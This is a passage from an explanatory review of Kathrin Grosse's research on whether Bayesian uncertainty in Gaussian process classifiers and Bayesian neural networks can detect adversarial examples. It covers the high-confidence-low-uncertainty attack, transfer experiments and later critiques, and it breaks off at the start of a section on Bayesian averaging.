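# Kathrin Grosse on Bayesian uncertainty as a defense against adversarial examples

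## Why was Bayesian uncertainty expected to expose adversarial examples?

Kathrin Grosse is a computer scientist who works on the security of machine learning. She completed her doctorate in 2021 at the CISPA Helmholtz Center and Saarland University in Germany, under Michael Backes. She is now a key researcher at SBA Research in Vienna and also works independently, according to her profile page there, *Kathrin Grosse*. Several of her papers concern adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into classes, mislabels them.

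Around 2017, a number of research groups hoped to catch adversarial examples with classifiers that report how uncertain each prediction is. Grosse tested this idea on one such family, Gaussian process classifiers, and then built an attack, the high-confidence-low-uncertainty (HCLU) example, that makes the classifier mislabel an input while reporting low uncertainty.

### Altered digits, altered apps and the softmax score

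In *Dropout Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks with Alpha-divergences*, Li and Gal (2017) altered images from MNIST, a collection of small grayscale handwritten digits, using the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), the simplest of the common attacks. FGSM changes each pixel's value by a fixed step in the direction that most lowers the network's score for its current answer. At a step of 0.2, with pixel values from 0 to 1, an ordinary neural network confidently mislabeled an altered 7 that still looked much like a 7.

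Malware detectors have the same weakness. In *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples*, Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017) used DREBIN, a set of 129,013 Android apps, and described each app with 955 yes-or-no features. One attack on a neural network changed the label by altering only about two of those features. The experiment did not test whether the altered app would still run or do harm, which a real attacker has to ensure.

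Researchers measure the size of such changes in different ways. L0 counts the altered features, L2 is the Euclidean length of the change, and L-infinity is the largest change to any one feature.

The score a neural network attaches to its label is an unreliable warning sign, because it can be high even when the input is unlike anything in the training data. The network's last layer produces one number per class, and the softmax function exponentiates each number and divides it by the sum of the exponentials, so the scores add up to 1. Grosse, Pfaff and colleagues (2018), in *The Limitations of Model Uncertainty in Adversarial Settings*, call this a "mere normalization" of the output. With two classes, the score depends only on the gap between the two numbers. A gap of 5 gives a score of 0.993, and a gap of 10 gives 0.99995. The softmax calculation doesn't check the input against the training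 data, and an unfamiliar input can produce a gap of 10 as easily as a familiar one. Smith and Gal (2018), in *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection*, give the extreme example of "fooling images", meaningless patterns far from all training data that networks nevertheless assign to a class with a high score.

### How a Gaussian process classifier works

A Gaussian process classifier (GPC) uses its training data in every prediction. Smith, Grosse and colleagues (2023) describe how in *Adversarial vulnerability bounds for Gaussian process classification*, starting with the simpler case of regression, where the outputs are numbers.

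The first ingredient is a kernel, a function that gives the similarity of two inputs. The usual choice, the radial basis function (RBF) kernel, is

k(x, x′) = v · exp(−‖x − x′‖² / 2l²)

Here v, the kernel's variance, is the similarity of an input to itself. The lengthscale l sets how fast similarity falls with distance.

The model then treats the values of the unknown function, at any finite set of inputs, as one draw from a joint Gaussian distribution with mean zero and with covariances given by the kernel. Once the values y at the training inputs are known, the value at a new input x∗ has a Gaussian distribution too, with

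mean = k∗ᵀK⁻¹y

variance = k∗∗ − k∗ᵀK⁻¹k∗

K is the table of similarities among the training points, k∗ lists the new input's similarity to each of them, and k∗∗ is the new input's similarity to itself. If the observations are noisy, the noise variance is added to the diagonal of K. The mean is a weighted sum over the training points. The variance starts at its prior value and shrinks as the new input gets closer to the training data. In the 2018 paper, Grosse and colleagues call the mean "confidence" and the variance "uncertainty".

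Class labels are not draws from a Gaussian, so classification takes more work. The function above becomes a hidden, or latent, function, and a logistic link function, σ(f) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶠ), turns its value into a probability. The distribution of the latent values given the labels now has no closed form. The Laplace approximation replaces it with a Gaussian that sits on its mode, f̂, the most probable set of latent values at the training points, and that has the same curvature there. The latent mean for a new input becomes k∗ᵀK⁻¹f̂, the regression formula with f̂ in place of the labels. A last step averages the link function over the latent distribution, and Smith and colleagues note that a larger latent variance pulls the resulting probability toward one half. (The 2018 paper describes the approximation as using a Laplace distribution. That is a slip; the approximating distribution is Gaussian.)

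### An example with two training points

Regression on a single feature is enough to illustrate the two numbers. In this example, one training point is at 0 with label −1, another is at 2 with label +1, and the lengthscale and the kernel's variance are both 1. The similarity between the two points is exp(−2), about 0.14, and the weights K⁻¹y are −1.16 and +1.16. A new input at 0.2 has similarity 0.98 to the first point and 0.20 to the second, so its mean is −1.16 × 0.98 + 1.16 × 0.20, or about −0.90. The same arithmetic gives the other rows.

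| Position of new input | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −0.90 | 0.035 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.35 |
| 1.8 | +0.90 | 0.035 |
| 3 | +0.69 | 0.63 |
| 5 | +0.01 | 1.00 |

At 5, the mean has fallen almost to zero and the variance is at its maximum. A softmax score does not behave this way. The variance also depends on more than the distance to the nearest training point. The inputs at 1 and 3 are both one unit from their nearest training point, but the input at 1, which lies between the two training points, has little more than half the variance of the input at 3, which lies outside them.

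The rows for 0.2 and 1.8 matter most for security because their variances are identical. The variance formula contains no labels, so a point close to the wrong class has the same variance as a point equally close to the right one. (This is exact only for regression. Under the Laplace approximation, the variance also depends on the curvature at the mode, and the mode depends on the labels.) If an attacker starts at 0.2 and stops just past the midpoint, the variance is ten times higher, which a detector could notice. But by continuing to 1.8, the attacker returns the variance to its starting value, so variance alone would not reveal the attack.

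Using uncertainty as a defense therefore assumes that a change small enough to leave a 7 looking like a 7 cannot bring the image close, as measured by the kernel, to the training examples of another digit. This holds in one dimension, where an input moved from 0.2 to 1.8 has become a different input, but the defense depends on it also holding in hundreds of dimensions.

### Bayesian neural networks

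Most of the early work used Bayesian neural networks (BNNs) instead of Gaussian processes, because BNNs handle large image collections better. A BNN has a probability distribution over weights rather than one fixed value for each. Training narrows this distribution to the values that fit the data, and the BNN's prediction is the average over all the networks in the distribution. Researchers can't compute that average exactly for a deep network, so they estimate it from a sample of networks. Monte Carlo dropout, the method that needs the least computation, runs the input through the network tens of times, switching off a new random subset of units each time. The sampled networks should agree where training data are plentiful but can differ elsewhere. BNNs and Gaussian processes are closely related, because a BNN with one hidden layer and Gaussian priors on its weights becomes a Gaussian process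 as the layer grows infinitely wide.

There are several ways to combine the sampled networks' predictions into one measure of uncertainty. Suppose half the networks assign an image a 100% probability of being a 1, and the other half assign it a 100% probability of being a 7. The averaged prediction is fifty-fifty, and its entropy, the standard measure of how spread out a prediction is, is one bit. If every network predicts fifty-fifty, the entropy is also one bit, but the predictions agree and the image itself is probably ambiguous. Mutual information, which is the entropy of the averaged prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions, is one bit in the first case and zero in the second. Smith and Gal argue that a detector needs this quantity because it should not flag a digit that is merely badly written. They also show that the variance of the softmax scores, which others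 had used without much justification, approximates mutual information.

Their paper also contains the awkward observation that mutual information can never exceed the entropy of the averaged prediction. An attack that pushes that prediction toward certainty in the wrong class therefore also pushes the mutual information toward zero, whether or not the attacker intended it.

### The case for uncertainty as a detector

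Natural images occupy a thin region, or manifold, in the space of all possible pixel combinations. In *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts* (2017), Feinman, Curtin and colleagues hypothesized that an adversarial perturbation that doesn't meaningfully change the picture must push it off that manifold, into a region without training data. The model's uncertainty should be high there.

Grosse's 2017 paper on statistical detection starts from nearly the same premise, that adversarial examples come from a different distribution than the training data, though its methods are not Bayesian. Grosse and colleagues ran a statistical test that compares two batches of inputs and estimates whether one distribution could have produced both. Fifty adversarial examples were enough for reliable detection in most settings. One attack on MNIST required 100, and a decision-tree attack that changed a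 single pixel went undetected even with 500. Since a batch test cannot identify individual adversarial inputs, they also trained networks with an extra class for adversarial examples. On MNIST, this method detected over 99% of FGSM examples and about 84% of those from the Jacobian-based saliency map approach (JSMA), which changes only a few pixels.

Feinman and colleagues built a detector that combines dropout uncertainty with an estimate of how densely training data surround an input in the network's last hidden layer. They measured its performance by ROC-AUC, the chance that it ranks a random adversarial example as more suspicious than a random harmless input, where guessing gives 50%. The detector scored 92.6% on MNIST, 85.5% on CIFAR-10 (small color photographs of ten kinds of object) and 90.2% on house numbers. These are good scores, but the researchers trained the detector on examples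 of the same attacks they used to test it.

One attack in that study kept pushing the image deeper into the wrong class after the label flipped. On CIFAR-10, only 4% of the resulting images had higher uncertainty than their originals, compared with 83% when the same attack stopped at the boundary. The density estimate caught most of the images from the extended attack, so the combined score hid the extent of the uncertainty measure's failure.

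Li and Gal found that their dropout networks also mislabeled the altered 7s, but with high entropy, which kept rising as the perturbation grew. When they steered digits step by step toward the class "0", the dropout networks were still fairly uncertain after 40 steps, and the images the networks confidently classified as "0" also looked like zeros to a person. Li and Gal cautioned that some attacks keep images near the data and that the problem needed much more research.

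### Carlini and Wagner's warning

In May 2017, Carlini and Wagner at Berkeley published *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, in which they tested ten detection methods, including both of Grosse's and both of Feinman's, against attackers with different amounts of knowledge, and defeated all ten.

Grosse's extra class flagged 98.5% of examples from a strong attack on MNIST when the attacker was unaware of it. When the attack targeted the defended network itself, it succeeded every time, and the average L2 change it needed rose only from 2.05 to 2.26. The batch test did worse, failing to distinguish 100 adversarial MNIST images from clean ones even though the attacker had not tried to evade it. Grosse and colleagues added a footnote to their paper conceding that optimization-based attacks get through.

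Dropout uncertainty was the hardest defense to beat. It caught 75% of the strong attack's examples on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10 when the attacker ignored it, and it still caught 60% in a first attempt at an attack designed to evade it. Carlini and Wagner then fixed a set of randomly thinned networks and searched for one image that all of them would assign to the target class. If every sampled network agrees, there is no spread to detect, and this attack succeeded 98% of the time. However, the required change to the image rose to 3.68 on MNIST, close to what a person would notice, and about fivefold on CIFAR-10, where it remained invisible.

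They called dropout uncertainty the only defense in the study that was "not completely broken" and named randomization the most promising direction for further work. But the successful attack uses a general method, in which the attacker finds out what the detector measures and includes it in the optimization.

### Idealized networks without adversarial examples

In November 2017, Rawat, Wistuba and Nicolae attacked four kinds of Bayesian neural network on MNIST in *Adversarial Phenomenon in the Eyes of Bayesian Deep Learning*. FGSM fooled all four, and their uncertainty rose with the strength of the attack, much as it did under random noise. However, the attack targeted only the predicted label, not the uncertainty. Some of the networks also gave confident predictions on certain kinds of pure noise, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that uncertainty measures distance from the data.

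Yarin Gal and Lewis Smith at Oxford (a different Smith from Grosse's co-author Michael T. Smith) made the most ambitious argument. Their 2018 paper, *Sufficient Conditions for Idealised Models to Have No Adversarial Examples*, proved that a BNN meeting two conditions cannot have adversarial examples. They count only confident errors, in which either a small change to a confidently classified input produces a confident prediction of another class, or the network makes a confident prediction far from all data. First, the network's architecture must keep predictions the same under every transformation that leaves the true label unchanged, such as shifting a digit sideways, so that each training point represents all its variants. Second, uncertainty must exceed a set threshold everywhere outside small neighborhoods of those points. They also assume that no training input has two labels.

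In the proof, the idealized network is exactly right on its training points and its output varies continuously, so around each point there is a ball in which the prediction stays correct and confident. Outside all the balls, the second condition keeps the mutual information high. The entropy is at least as high as the mutual information, so the prediction cannot be confident there. The prediction for every input is therefore either correct and confident or not confident.

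The argument depends mostly on the second condition, which nearly assumes the conclusion. Gal and Smith acknowledge that they have not shown such a network to exist, and that a Gaussian process may also fail the condition if its kernel lets uncertainty grow too slowly. In the two-point example, raising the lengthscale from 1 to 3 lowers the variance at position 5 from 1.00 to about 0.48 and raises the mean from 0.01 to about 1.8, well above its value at the training point, so the model becomes more confident far from the data than at the training point.

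They did offer evidence that a good approximation helps. They used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, an accurate but slow way to sample a network's weights, on a synthetic digit set. A strong attack changed the label in 14% of cases, only slightly more than the 10% for random noise of the same size. For an ordinary network, the attack changed the label in 52% of cases and noise in 3%. This attack, too, targeted only the label and not the uncertainty.

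Approximations that take little compute did less well. Smith and Gal mapped the uncertainty of a dropout network and found regions away from the data where it was wrongly low. Gaussian processes seemed to avoid this problem. With an RBF kernel, the variance rises smoothly in every direction away from the training points, and the prediction averages over infinitely many decision functions, so an attacker has no single boundary to target. In 2018, Grosse and colleagues gave both properties as reasons for choosing Gaussian processes.

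## Did Gaussian process uncertainty catch attacks, and how was it then fooled?

Grosse's group first tested Gaussian process uncertainty against attacks in *How Wrong Am I?* (Grosse, Pfaff and colleagues, November 2017). They found that most attacks noticeably changed the uncertainty, and that a simple detector based on this worked on some kinds of data. In December 2018 the same four researchers posted the long first version of *The Limitations of Model Uncertainty in Adversarial Settings*, which has a better detector and an attack designed to get past it. They withdrew the 2017 paper a month later. In November 2019 they replaced the long version with a short one written for a workshop on Bayesian deep learning.

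Grosse describes each person's contribution in her doctoral thesis, *Why is Machine Learning Security so hard?* (2020). The project began when Backes contacted the machine learning researcher Neil Lawrence. Lawrence's postdoctoral researcher, Michael T. Smith, contributed the first attacks on Gaussian processes, which Grosse refined. David Pfaff proposed the detector and Grosse evaluated it. She devised the attack on uncertainty while extending the paper. The 2018 paper also reuses the data and most of the attacks from 2017, so the withdrawal looks more like a replacement than a retraction of faulty results.

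### The 2017 detector

Grosse and colleagues used four tasks with two classes each: telling malicious PDF files from harmless ones (1,223 mostly binary features), spam from other email (57 features, mainly word and character frequencies), MNIST 1s from 9s, and MNIST 3s from 8s.

To attack a Gaussian process classifier (GPC), they needed to know how its output changes with each feature of the input. The RBF kernel makes this easy. The similarity between an input x∗ and a training point x changes with feature i at the rate

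(xᵢ − x∗ᵢ) · k(x, x∗) / l²

and a weighted sum of these rates over all training points gives the slope of the latent mean. The attacks ignored the variance, because in a two-class problem the label flips only when the latent mean changes sign. A larger variance never moves the predicted probability across one half.

One of the new attacks, GPFGS, moves every feature by a fixed step, as FGSM does. The other, GPJM, follows JSMA and changes one feature at a time, starting with the one with the steepest slope. GPJM fooled the GPC on every 1-versus-9 image, 71% of the emails and 31% of the 3-versus-8 images. It succeeded on only about a quarter of the PDF files, for which the team had to approximate the inverse of the kernel matrix. The team also ran older attacks on other classifiers, mostly neural networks, and tested the GPC on the resulting examples.

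The team computed 95% intervals for the latent mean and latent variance on benign test data. The detector rejected any input for which either value fell outside its interval. The table gives the percentage of inputs rejected, and the ranges cover the different models on which the team built the attacks.

| Task | Benign inputs | FGSM-type, step 0.1 | FGSM-type, step 0.4 | JSMA-type | Carlini and Wagner, L2 |
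|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 8.1 | 6–45 | 89–100 | 97–100 | 0–0.2 |
| 1 versus 9 | 8.9 | 4–9 | 48–100 | 6–31 | 0–0.2 |
| 3 versus 8 | 0.4 | 0–5 | under 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| PDF malware | 11.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | not run |

On spam, the rule caught nearly everything from the JSMA-type attacks and from large FGSM steps. Results on 1 versus 9 were mixed. The rule usually caught a step of 0.4, but that is 40% of a pixel's range and anyone would notice it. On 3 versus 8, the rule barely helped. On malware, it rejected benign data more often than it rejected any of the attacks, including Carlini and Wagner's L0 attack, at 7% to 11%. Grosse and colleagues judged that the defense worked reasonably well on two of the four data sets.

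The rejection rates of 0.4% and 11% in the benign column are odd, because two intervals that each held exactly 95% of the benign data would together reject between 5% and 10% of it. The team probably calculated the limits from an average and a measure of spread, which works poorly when the values are far from normally distributed.

The L2 column is worrying because Carlini and Wagner's attack makes the smallest changes and the rule almost never rejected its examples. On the spam data, average variance was 6.2 for benign emails. GPFGS raised it to 38 at a step of 0.1 and 216 at 0.4, while the L2 attack lowered it to between 0.6 and 0.8. On 1 versus 9, the L2 attack lowered the average from 6.4 to about 3.4. The L2 examples therefore looked more like the training data than ordinary inputs did.

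The 2018 paper conjectures that this happens because the RBF kernel measures similarity by L2 distance, so an attack that keeps the L2 change small also keeps the change small by the kernel's measure. That would explain why the variance stays about the same, but not why it falls. For the variance to fall, the attack has to move the input toward training points, and a small change could just as well move it away from them. The paper also suggests that an attacker can find stealthier examples by optimizing the L2 distance directly, because it is differentiable.

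The L2 figures also call for caution. The team built these examples on neural networks, not on the GPC, and the rejection rates appear to include examples that the GPC still classified correctly, which would do no harm if accepted.

### A better rejection rule

For the 2018 paper, the team set the limits using held-out data, benign inputs used neither for training nor for the final test. They sorted the held-out inputs that the GPC classified correctly by confidence and used the fourth-lowest and fourth-highest values as the limits. They did the same for uncertainty, and the GPC then rejected any input outside either range. With 1,000 held-out inputs, the rule would reject at most 12 of them, three at each end of each range. The ranges also widen as the held-out set grows, because a larger set contains more extreme values.

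They scored the defended classifier by accuracy, counting an attacked input as correct if the GPC either rejected it or gave it its original label. They counted a rejected benign input as an error.

By this count, accuracy was generally above 90%. It was above 97% on 3 versus 8, and above 95% on malware except against the JSMA-type attack built on the GPC. On 1 versus 9, the exceptions were the L2 attack and one FGSM variant with a large step. The clearest failure was on spam, where accuracy fell to around 36% for FGSM steps of intermediate size. These steps were evidently large enough to flip the label but too small to push the uncertainty out of range. In 2017, the GPC had scored 35% against a step of 0.1 with no defense.

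Some of the high scores are less impressive than they look. On 3 versus 8, the 2017 rule caught almost nothing and the 2018 rule scored 97%, but the 97% counts every attack that failed to change the label as a success for the defense. Many attacks failed because most came from other models. On malware, the paper reports that guessing is 96% accurate, because most of the files belong to one class. If the attacked files had the same mix, a score above 95% is no evidence that the rule worked.

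The GPC was usually less confident when it was wrong, whether or not the input had been tampered with, but its uncertainty hardly differed between right and wrong answers. This fits the variance formula, which contains no labels. Uncertainty rose with the size of the change to the input and stayed at the benign level for the smallest FGSM steps, so it mostly detected attacks that changed the input a lot.

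### The high-confidence-low-uncertainty attack

None of the attacks so far had tried to control the uncertainty. The 2018 paper turns the rejection rule's two measurements into constraints on the attacker. Given an input x, the attacker looks for the change δ that solves

minimize ‖δ‖₂

subject to confidence(x + δ) > 0.95

and variance(x + δ) ≤ variance(x)

The first line keeps the altered input close to the original. The second requires the GPC to choose the wrong class with confidence above 0.95, so barely crossing the boundary is not enough. (The printed formula omits the word "wrong". Without it, an input that the GPC already classifies correctly with that confidence would need no change.) The third line prevents uncertainty from rising above its value for the original input. In the two-point example, this constraint forces the attacker to go on to 1.8. Grosse also limits each feature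 so that no pixel takes a value outside the normal range.

The team attacked a GPC because solving this problem efficiently requires functions that change smoothly with the input. A GPC has exact formulas for the slope of both its mean and its variance. The uncertainty of a Bayesian neural network is very uneven, so its slope at one point is a poor guide to where it will be lower. The researchers were also interested in Bayesian neural networks, so they built examples using the GPC and later tried them on such a network.

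The attack assumes a well-informed opponent. In the thesis's threat model the attacker knows the features, the type of classifier and the training data.

The attack nearly always worked. In the 2018 paper, it succeeded on every input for three of the tasks and on 93% of inputs for 3 versus 8. The 2019 version dropped malware and added two pairs from Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grayscale pictures of clothing. In that version, the attack succeeded on every input for every task. Grosse notes that confidence often stopped at around 0.948, just short of the solver's 0.95 target, though a gap of 0.002 hardly matters in practice.

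### Low uncertainty costs the attacker almost nothing

The team also ran the attack without the uncertainty constraint to measure the constraint's effect. The table, from Grosse, compares the resulting high-confidence examples with the full HCLU examples. Sizes are averages per feature, and the last column gives the difference in uncertainty.

| Task | Change, confidence only | Change, HCLU | Difference in uncertainty |
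|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 0.006 | 0.008 | 2.35 |
| Fashion-MNIST, trousers versus ankle boots | 0.194 | 0.194 | 0.0 |
| Fashion-MNIST, sandals versus sneakers | 0.019 | 0.019 | 0.89 |
| MNIST, 1 versus 9 | 0.053 | 0.053 | 0.31 |
| MNIST, 3 versus 8 | 0.029 | 0.030 | 0.74 |

On the image tasks, the two attacks need changes of practically the same size. The largest relative gap is on spam, 0.006 against 0.008, but the spread within each group is as large as the averages. The 2018 paper found much the same, with a difference in strength only on 3 versus 8. Without the uncertainty constraint, the examples often had higher uncertainty than their originals. With it, uncertainty was lower on every task except trousers versus ankle boots. The attacker can get low uncertainty by changing slightly different features, with almost no increase in the size of the change.

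Grosse concludes that the GPC learns slightly different features for confidence and for uncertainty. That may be so, but part of the explanation is probably how a GPC computes its probabilities. If "confidence" means the probability after averaging over the latent distribution, as a target of 0.95 suggests, then high variance already pulls that probability toward 0.5. By a standard approximation, reaching 0.95 takes a latent mean of about 3.5 when the latent variance is 1, and about 10 when it is 27. Far from the data the latent mean shrinks toward zero, so a confident wrong answer is hard to get there. An attacker who aims only for confidence therefore has to stay fairly close to the training points, and the second constraint adds little.

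This result counts against the defense. A second measurement is useful if an attacker who satisfies the first has difficulty satisfying the second, and in these experiments attackers had hardly any difficulty.

### How big were the changes?

An attack on uncertainty is only interesting if a person would still give the altered input its original label. If a "3" has really become an "8", the classifier is right to call it one. The 2018 paper reports average L2 changes of 0.64 on spam, 23.4 on 3 versus 8, 39.5 on malware and 47.4 on 1 versus 9. The last two can't be correct as described. If each of the 784 pixels in an MNIST image ranges from 0 to 1, changing every pixel from black to white gives an L2 change of only √784, or 28. For the 1,223 malware features on the same scale, the maximum is about 35.

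Multiplying the later table's per-feature averages by 784 gives 23.5 for 3 versus 8 and 41.6 for 1 versus 9, close to the 2018 figures. So both versions may have summed the absolute pixel changes, in which case the true L2 lengths would be smaller, possibly as small as 1 or 2. But neither text gives the calculation, and the 2018 formulation doesn't limit pixel values, so some pixels may also have gone out of range. The sizes therefore can't be compared with those of other attacks.

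The pictures help somewhat, because most of the altered digits and clothes still look like their originals. However, both the 2018 paper and the thesis show the examples with the smallest changes, so the typical example may look worse. Trousers versus ankle boots is the doubtful case, with an average change per pixel nearly four times that of 1 versus 9.

Malware examples can't be checked by eye the way images can. Most of the PDF features are binary, so a file either has the feature or it doesn't, but the HCLU optimization problem doesn't require its solution to use whole values or correspond to a working file. The 2018 malware result is therefore evidence about the classifier's decision surface, and much weaker evidence of whether someone could get a real malicious PDF past it.

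### The missing test

The team built the HCLU attack to circumvent their rejection rule, but neither the 2018 paper, including its appendix, nor the thesis reports how many HCLU examples the rule catches. The success rates of 93% and 100% are for the attack on the GPC, not for evading the rule.

The constraints make it likely that most examples would pass the rule. If the original input was below the upper limit on uncertainty, its HCLU version is too, and a confidence of about 0.95 should be normal for a correctly classified input. But the rule also has a lower limit on uncertainty, which the attack isn't constrained to respect, so an example unusually close to a training point could be rejected for being too certain. This probably doesn't happen often, since the L2 attack also lowers uncertainty and was one of the few that got past the rule on 1 versus 9, but it would have been easy to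 check.

Grosse and colleagues concluded in 2018 that defenses based only on Bayesian confidence and uncertainty work against conventional attacks, or against an attacker who doesn't know about them. In the thesis, Grosse goes further and writes that Bayesian uncertainty in particular "should not be used as a defense". The experiments support the 2018 conclusion well. The advice in the thesis is reasonable for anyone relying on a Gaussian process classifier like those tested, but the evidence comes from small problems.

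All the tasks have two classes, and the 2019 version trained on only 750 samples. The sample size could matter a lot, because the attacker's uncertainty limit is the uncertainty of the original input. With few training points, ordinary inputs are fairly far from the data, so the limit is high. More training data would lower the limit but also put more examples of the wrong class near the original input, so it isn't obvious whether more data would help the attacker or the defender.

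The attack can also fail. *Gaussian Process Classification with GPy*, a demonstration notebook for the open-source Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, runs it on 100 training points arranged in two interlocking half-moons. When the attack is set to optimize for confidence, some examples move into regions without data and never approach the other class, because the GPC's gradients can point away from the data in every direction. The notebook also lets the user tighten the uncertainty limit. At a setting of 0.9, the classifier must be less uncertain about the altered input than about the original, which forces the altered input closer to the training data.

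## Do other models and other uncertainty measures fail in the same way?

Grosse's team tested whether other models share the GPC's weakness by giving their HCLU examples to other classifiers and counting the errors. This is called a test of transfer. Grosse writes in her thesis that a discussion with David Pfaff led her to include Bayesian neural networks.

### Transfer to other classifiers

In 2018, Grosse and colleagues tested a BNN, an ordinary neural network and two support vector machines (SVMs). An SVM separates two classes with the boundary that leaves the widest margin. One SVM was linear and the other used an RBF kernel, as the GPC does. The table shows each classifier's accuracy in percent on benign inputs, then its approximate accuracy on HCLU examples.

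| Task | BNN | Ordinary network | Linear SVM | RBF SVM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 versus 9 | 98.8 → 5 | 99.6 → 1 | 99.5 → 1 | 99.6 → 1 |
| 3 versus 8 | 96.6 → 20 | 98.6 → 20 | 96.8 → below 20 | 97.4 → 20 |
| Spam | 91.6 → 10 | 94.2 → 10 | 90.1 → 50 | 80.1 → guessing |
| PDF malware | 99.2 → 5 | 99.9 → 1 | 99.9 → 1 | 99.7 → guessing |

On 1 versus 9, the BNN classified 5% of these images correctly, far below the 53% that guessing would give. It gave the other 95% the label the attacker wanted.

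The two entries marked "guessing" are harder to interpret. Elsewhere in the paper, the team puts guessing at 70% for spam and 96% for malware. If those figures apply here, the attack hardly hurt the RBF SVM on malware, which is odd because its kernel is the most similar to the GPC's. This may be because an RBF SVM gives the same label to everything far from its training data. If the HCLU files were far from that data by the SVM's measure, and it labeled them all as the larger class, it would score exactly the guessing rate.

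The 2019 version repeated the test on spam, digits and clothing, with similar results. The ordinary network was somewhat more robust on 3 versus 8 and on sandals versus sneakers, but accuracy still dropped a lot in every case.

### Was the Bayesian network's uncertainty low?

Accuracy alone doesn't show whether uncertainty would have exposed these errors, so the team sampled many predictions from the BNN for each input and used their mean as confidence and their variance as uncertainty. For comparison, they did the same with examples from Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack on an ordinary network.

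The BNN was generally confident when it was right and uncertain when it was wrong, both on benign data and on the Carlini and Wagner examples. On HCLU examples, it was often confident and certain about its errors, and it had low confidence in some of the examples it got right. The Carlini and Wagner examples also caused fewer errors than the HCLU examples in the 2019 test, leaving accuracy between 50% and more than 90%. Grosse and colleagues concluded that different Bayesian models learn similar confidence and uncertainty features, and that such measures therefore cannot serve as a defense.

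The finding about uncertainty adds less than it seems to, because a BNN that is confidently wrong must also have low variance across its sampled predictions, whatever features it has learned. These predictions are probabilities, and the variance of numbers between 0 and 1 with mean m cannot exceed m(1 − m). When the BNN gives the wrong class a mean probability of 0.95, the variance is at most 0.0475, compared with a maximum of 0.25 when the mean is 0.5.

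The BNN's confidence in its wrong answers on HCLU examples still needs explaining, and similar uncertainty features are only one possible explanation. HCLU examples may instead lie deep inside the wrong class's region, where any accurate model would be confident. The ordinary network and the linear SVM also misclassified most of the digits, and neither has Bayesian uncertainty features. The team could have distinguished between the two explanations, because they had also built examples on the GPC without the uncertainty constraint. If the models share uncertainty features, the BNN should be more uncertain about those examples than about HCLU examples. The team did not report this comparison in either version.

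The comparison with Carlini and Wagner's attack has a different problem. The team doesn't report how much that attack changed the inputs, so HCLU examples may transfer better only because they change the input more. The two attacks also aimed for different levels of confidence. Carlini and Wagner's attack has a setting for the minimum gap between the source network's outputs before the softmax. In 2019 the team set it to 0.7, which corresponds to a softmax score of about 0.67 on a two-class task, while the HCLU attack aims for 0.95.

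The 2018 experiments partly answer this objection. They used a gap of 20, which corresponds to a score of practically 1, and the BNN still did not make confident errors. The team also raised the gap as far as 80 and tested the resulting inputs on the GPC, though not on the BNN. The GPC's accuracy and confidence did not change consistently. Since a larger gap generally requires a larger change to the input, this test is the closest thing to a comparison across sizes of change, and it supports Grosse's view that confidence on an ordinary network is different from Bayesian confidence.

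The BNN results are also hard to turn into a security estimate. The team presents them as histograms with 25 equal bins between 0 and 1, but the variance can't exceed 0.25, so all the uncertainty values fall into the lowest seven. The paper includes no detection rates, so readers can't tell how many of the errors a rejection rule would have caught.

Finally, the attacker in these experiments did not know the BNN but had trained a GPC on the same data. Grosse and colleagues call the attack "black-box" in their conclusions and "gray-box" in their threat model, and gray-box fits better. The shared data matters because HCLU examples get their low uncertainty by staying close to training points. As a partial check, the 2019 version tests a second GPC trained on a different subset, which also lost accuracy. However, two subsets of the same digit collection are very alike, and the team reports only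 the second GPC's accuracy, not its uncertainty.

### Attacking the Bayesian network directly

In *Attacking Bayes*, Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024) gave the attacker full access to the BNN, so the attack did not need to transfer from another model. Their combined attack, much like HCLU, aims for a wrong label and lower uncertainty than the clean inputs have. This makes their study the most direct test of Grosse's conclusion on neural networks. It does not test her transfer result, because they leave attacks without access to the BNN for future work.

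The researchers trained BNNs in four ways: Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), Monte Carlo dropout, and two forms of variational inference, which approximates the true distribution with a simpler one, either over the network's weights or over the functions it computes. The test set was half clean and half adversarial. A detector rejected the inputs with the highest entropy first, and the researchers averaged the accuracy on the remaining inputs over rejection rates from 0% to 99%. If the network gets every clean input right and every adversarial one wrong, a perfect detector scores 87.5%, a random one 50%, and one that rejects all the clean inputs first 12.5%. The table gives the scores under the combined attack.

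| Training method | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 60.2 | 41.3 | not run |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 27.3 | 28.9 | 19.7 |
| Variational inference over weights | 20.3 | 24.9 | 19.9 |
| Variational inference over functions | 17.5 | 24.2 | 20.1 |

All but one of these scores are below 50%, so a user would have done better to reject inputs at random. The exception is HMC on MNIST. Feng and colleagues write that all methods failed and came quite close to the minimum, but that overstates the failure of HMC, the most accurate sampling method, which kept some ability to detect attacks on the easiest data. It's not clear whether that would hold for larger models, because their HMC network had only about 100,000 parameters.

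In most cases, an attack that targeted only the label did nearly as much damage as one that also targeted uncertainty. The label-only attack was projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many small FGSM-like steps while keeping the total change within a limit. PGD keeps pushing toward the wrong class after the label flips, which also lowers the entropy. On MNIST, the dropout detector scored 24.6% under PGD and 83.3% under single-step FGSM. Much of the early optimism about BNNs came from tests with FGSM.

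Feng and colleagues also reran Smith and Gal's 2018 experiment on photographs of cats and dogs. The original results had suggested that a dropout network's mutual information could help detect attacks. Feng and colleagues found three errors in the code, one of which clipped the noisy comparison images so severely that they all looked alike to the network. After they fixed the errors, detection was no better than chance, and mutual information had no advantage over plain entropy.

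Their main tests on MNIST let each pixel change by up to 0.3, or 30% of its range, which a person would notice. On CIFAR-10 the limit was 8/255, which is hard to see, and detection failed there too. How well uncertainty detects smaller changes to digits is still an open question, which Feng and colleagues leave to future work.

### The argument that Bayesian averaging defeats gradient attacks

Other researchers argue that BNNs resist attacks that try to change the predicted label. If so, there would be fewer wrong answers, and low uncertainty on them would matter less. Carbone, Laurenti and colleagues (2020) argued this in *Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Gradient-Based Attacks* for a limiting case with infinitely wide, fully trained networks and unlimited data.

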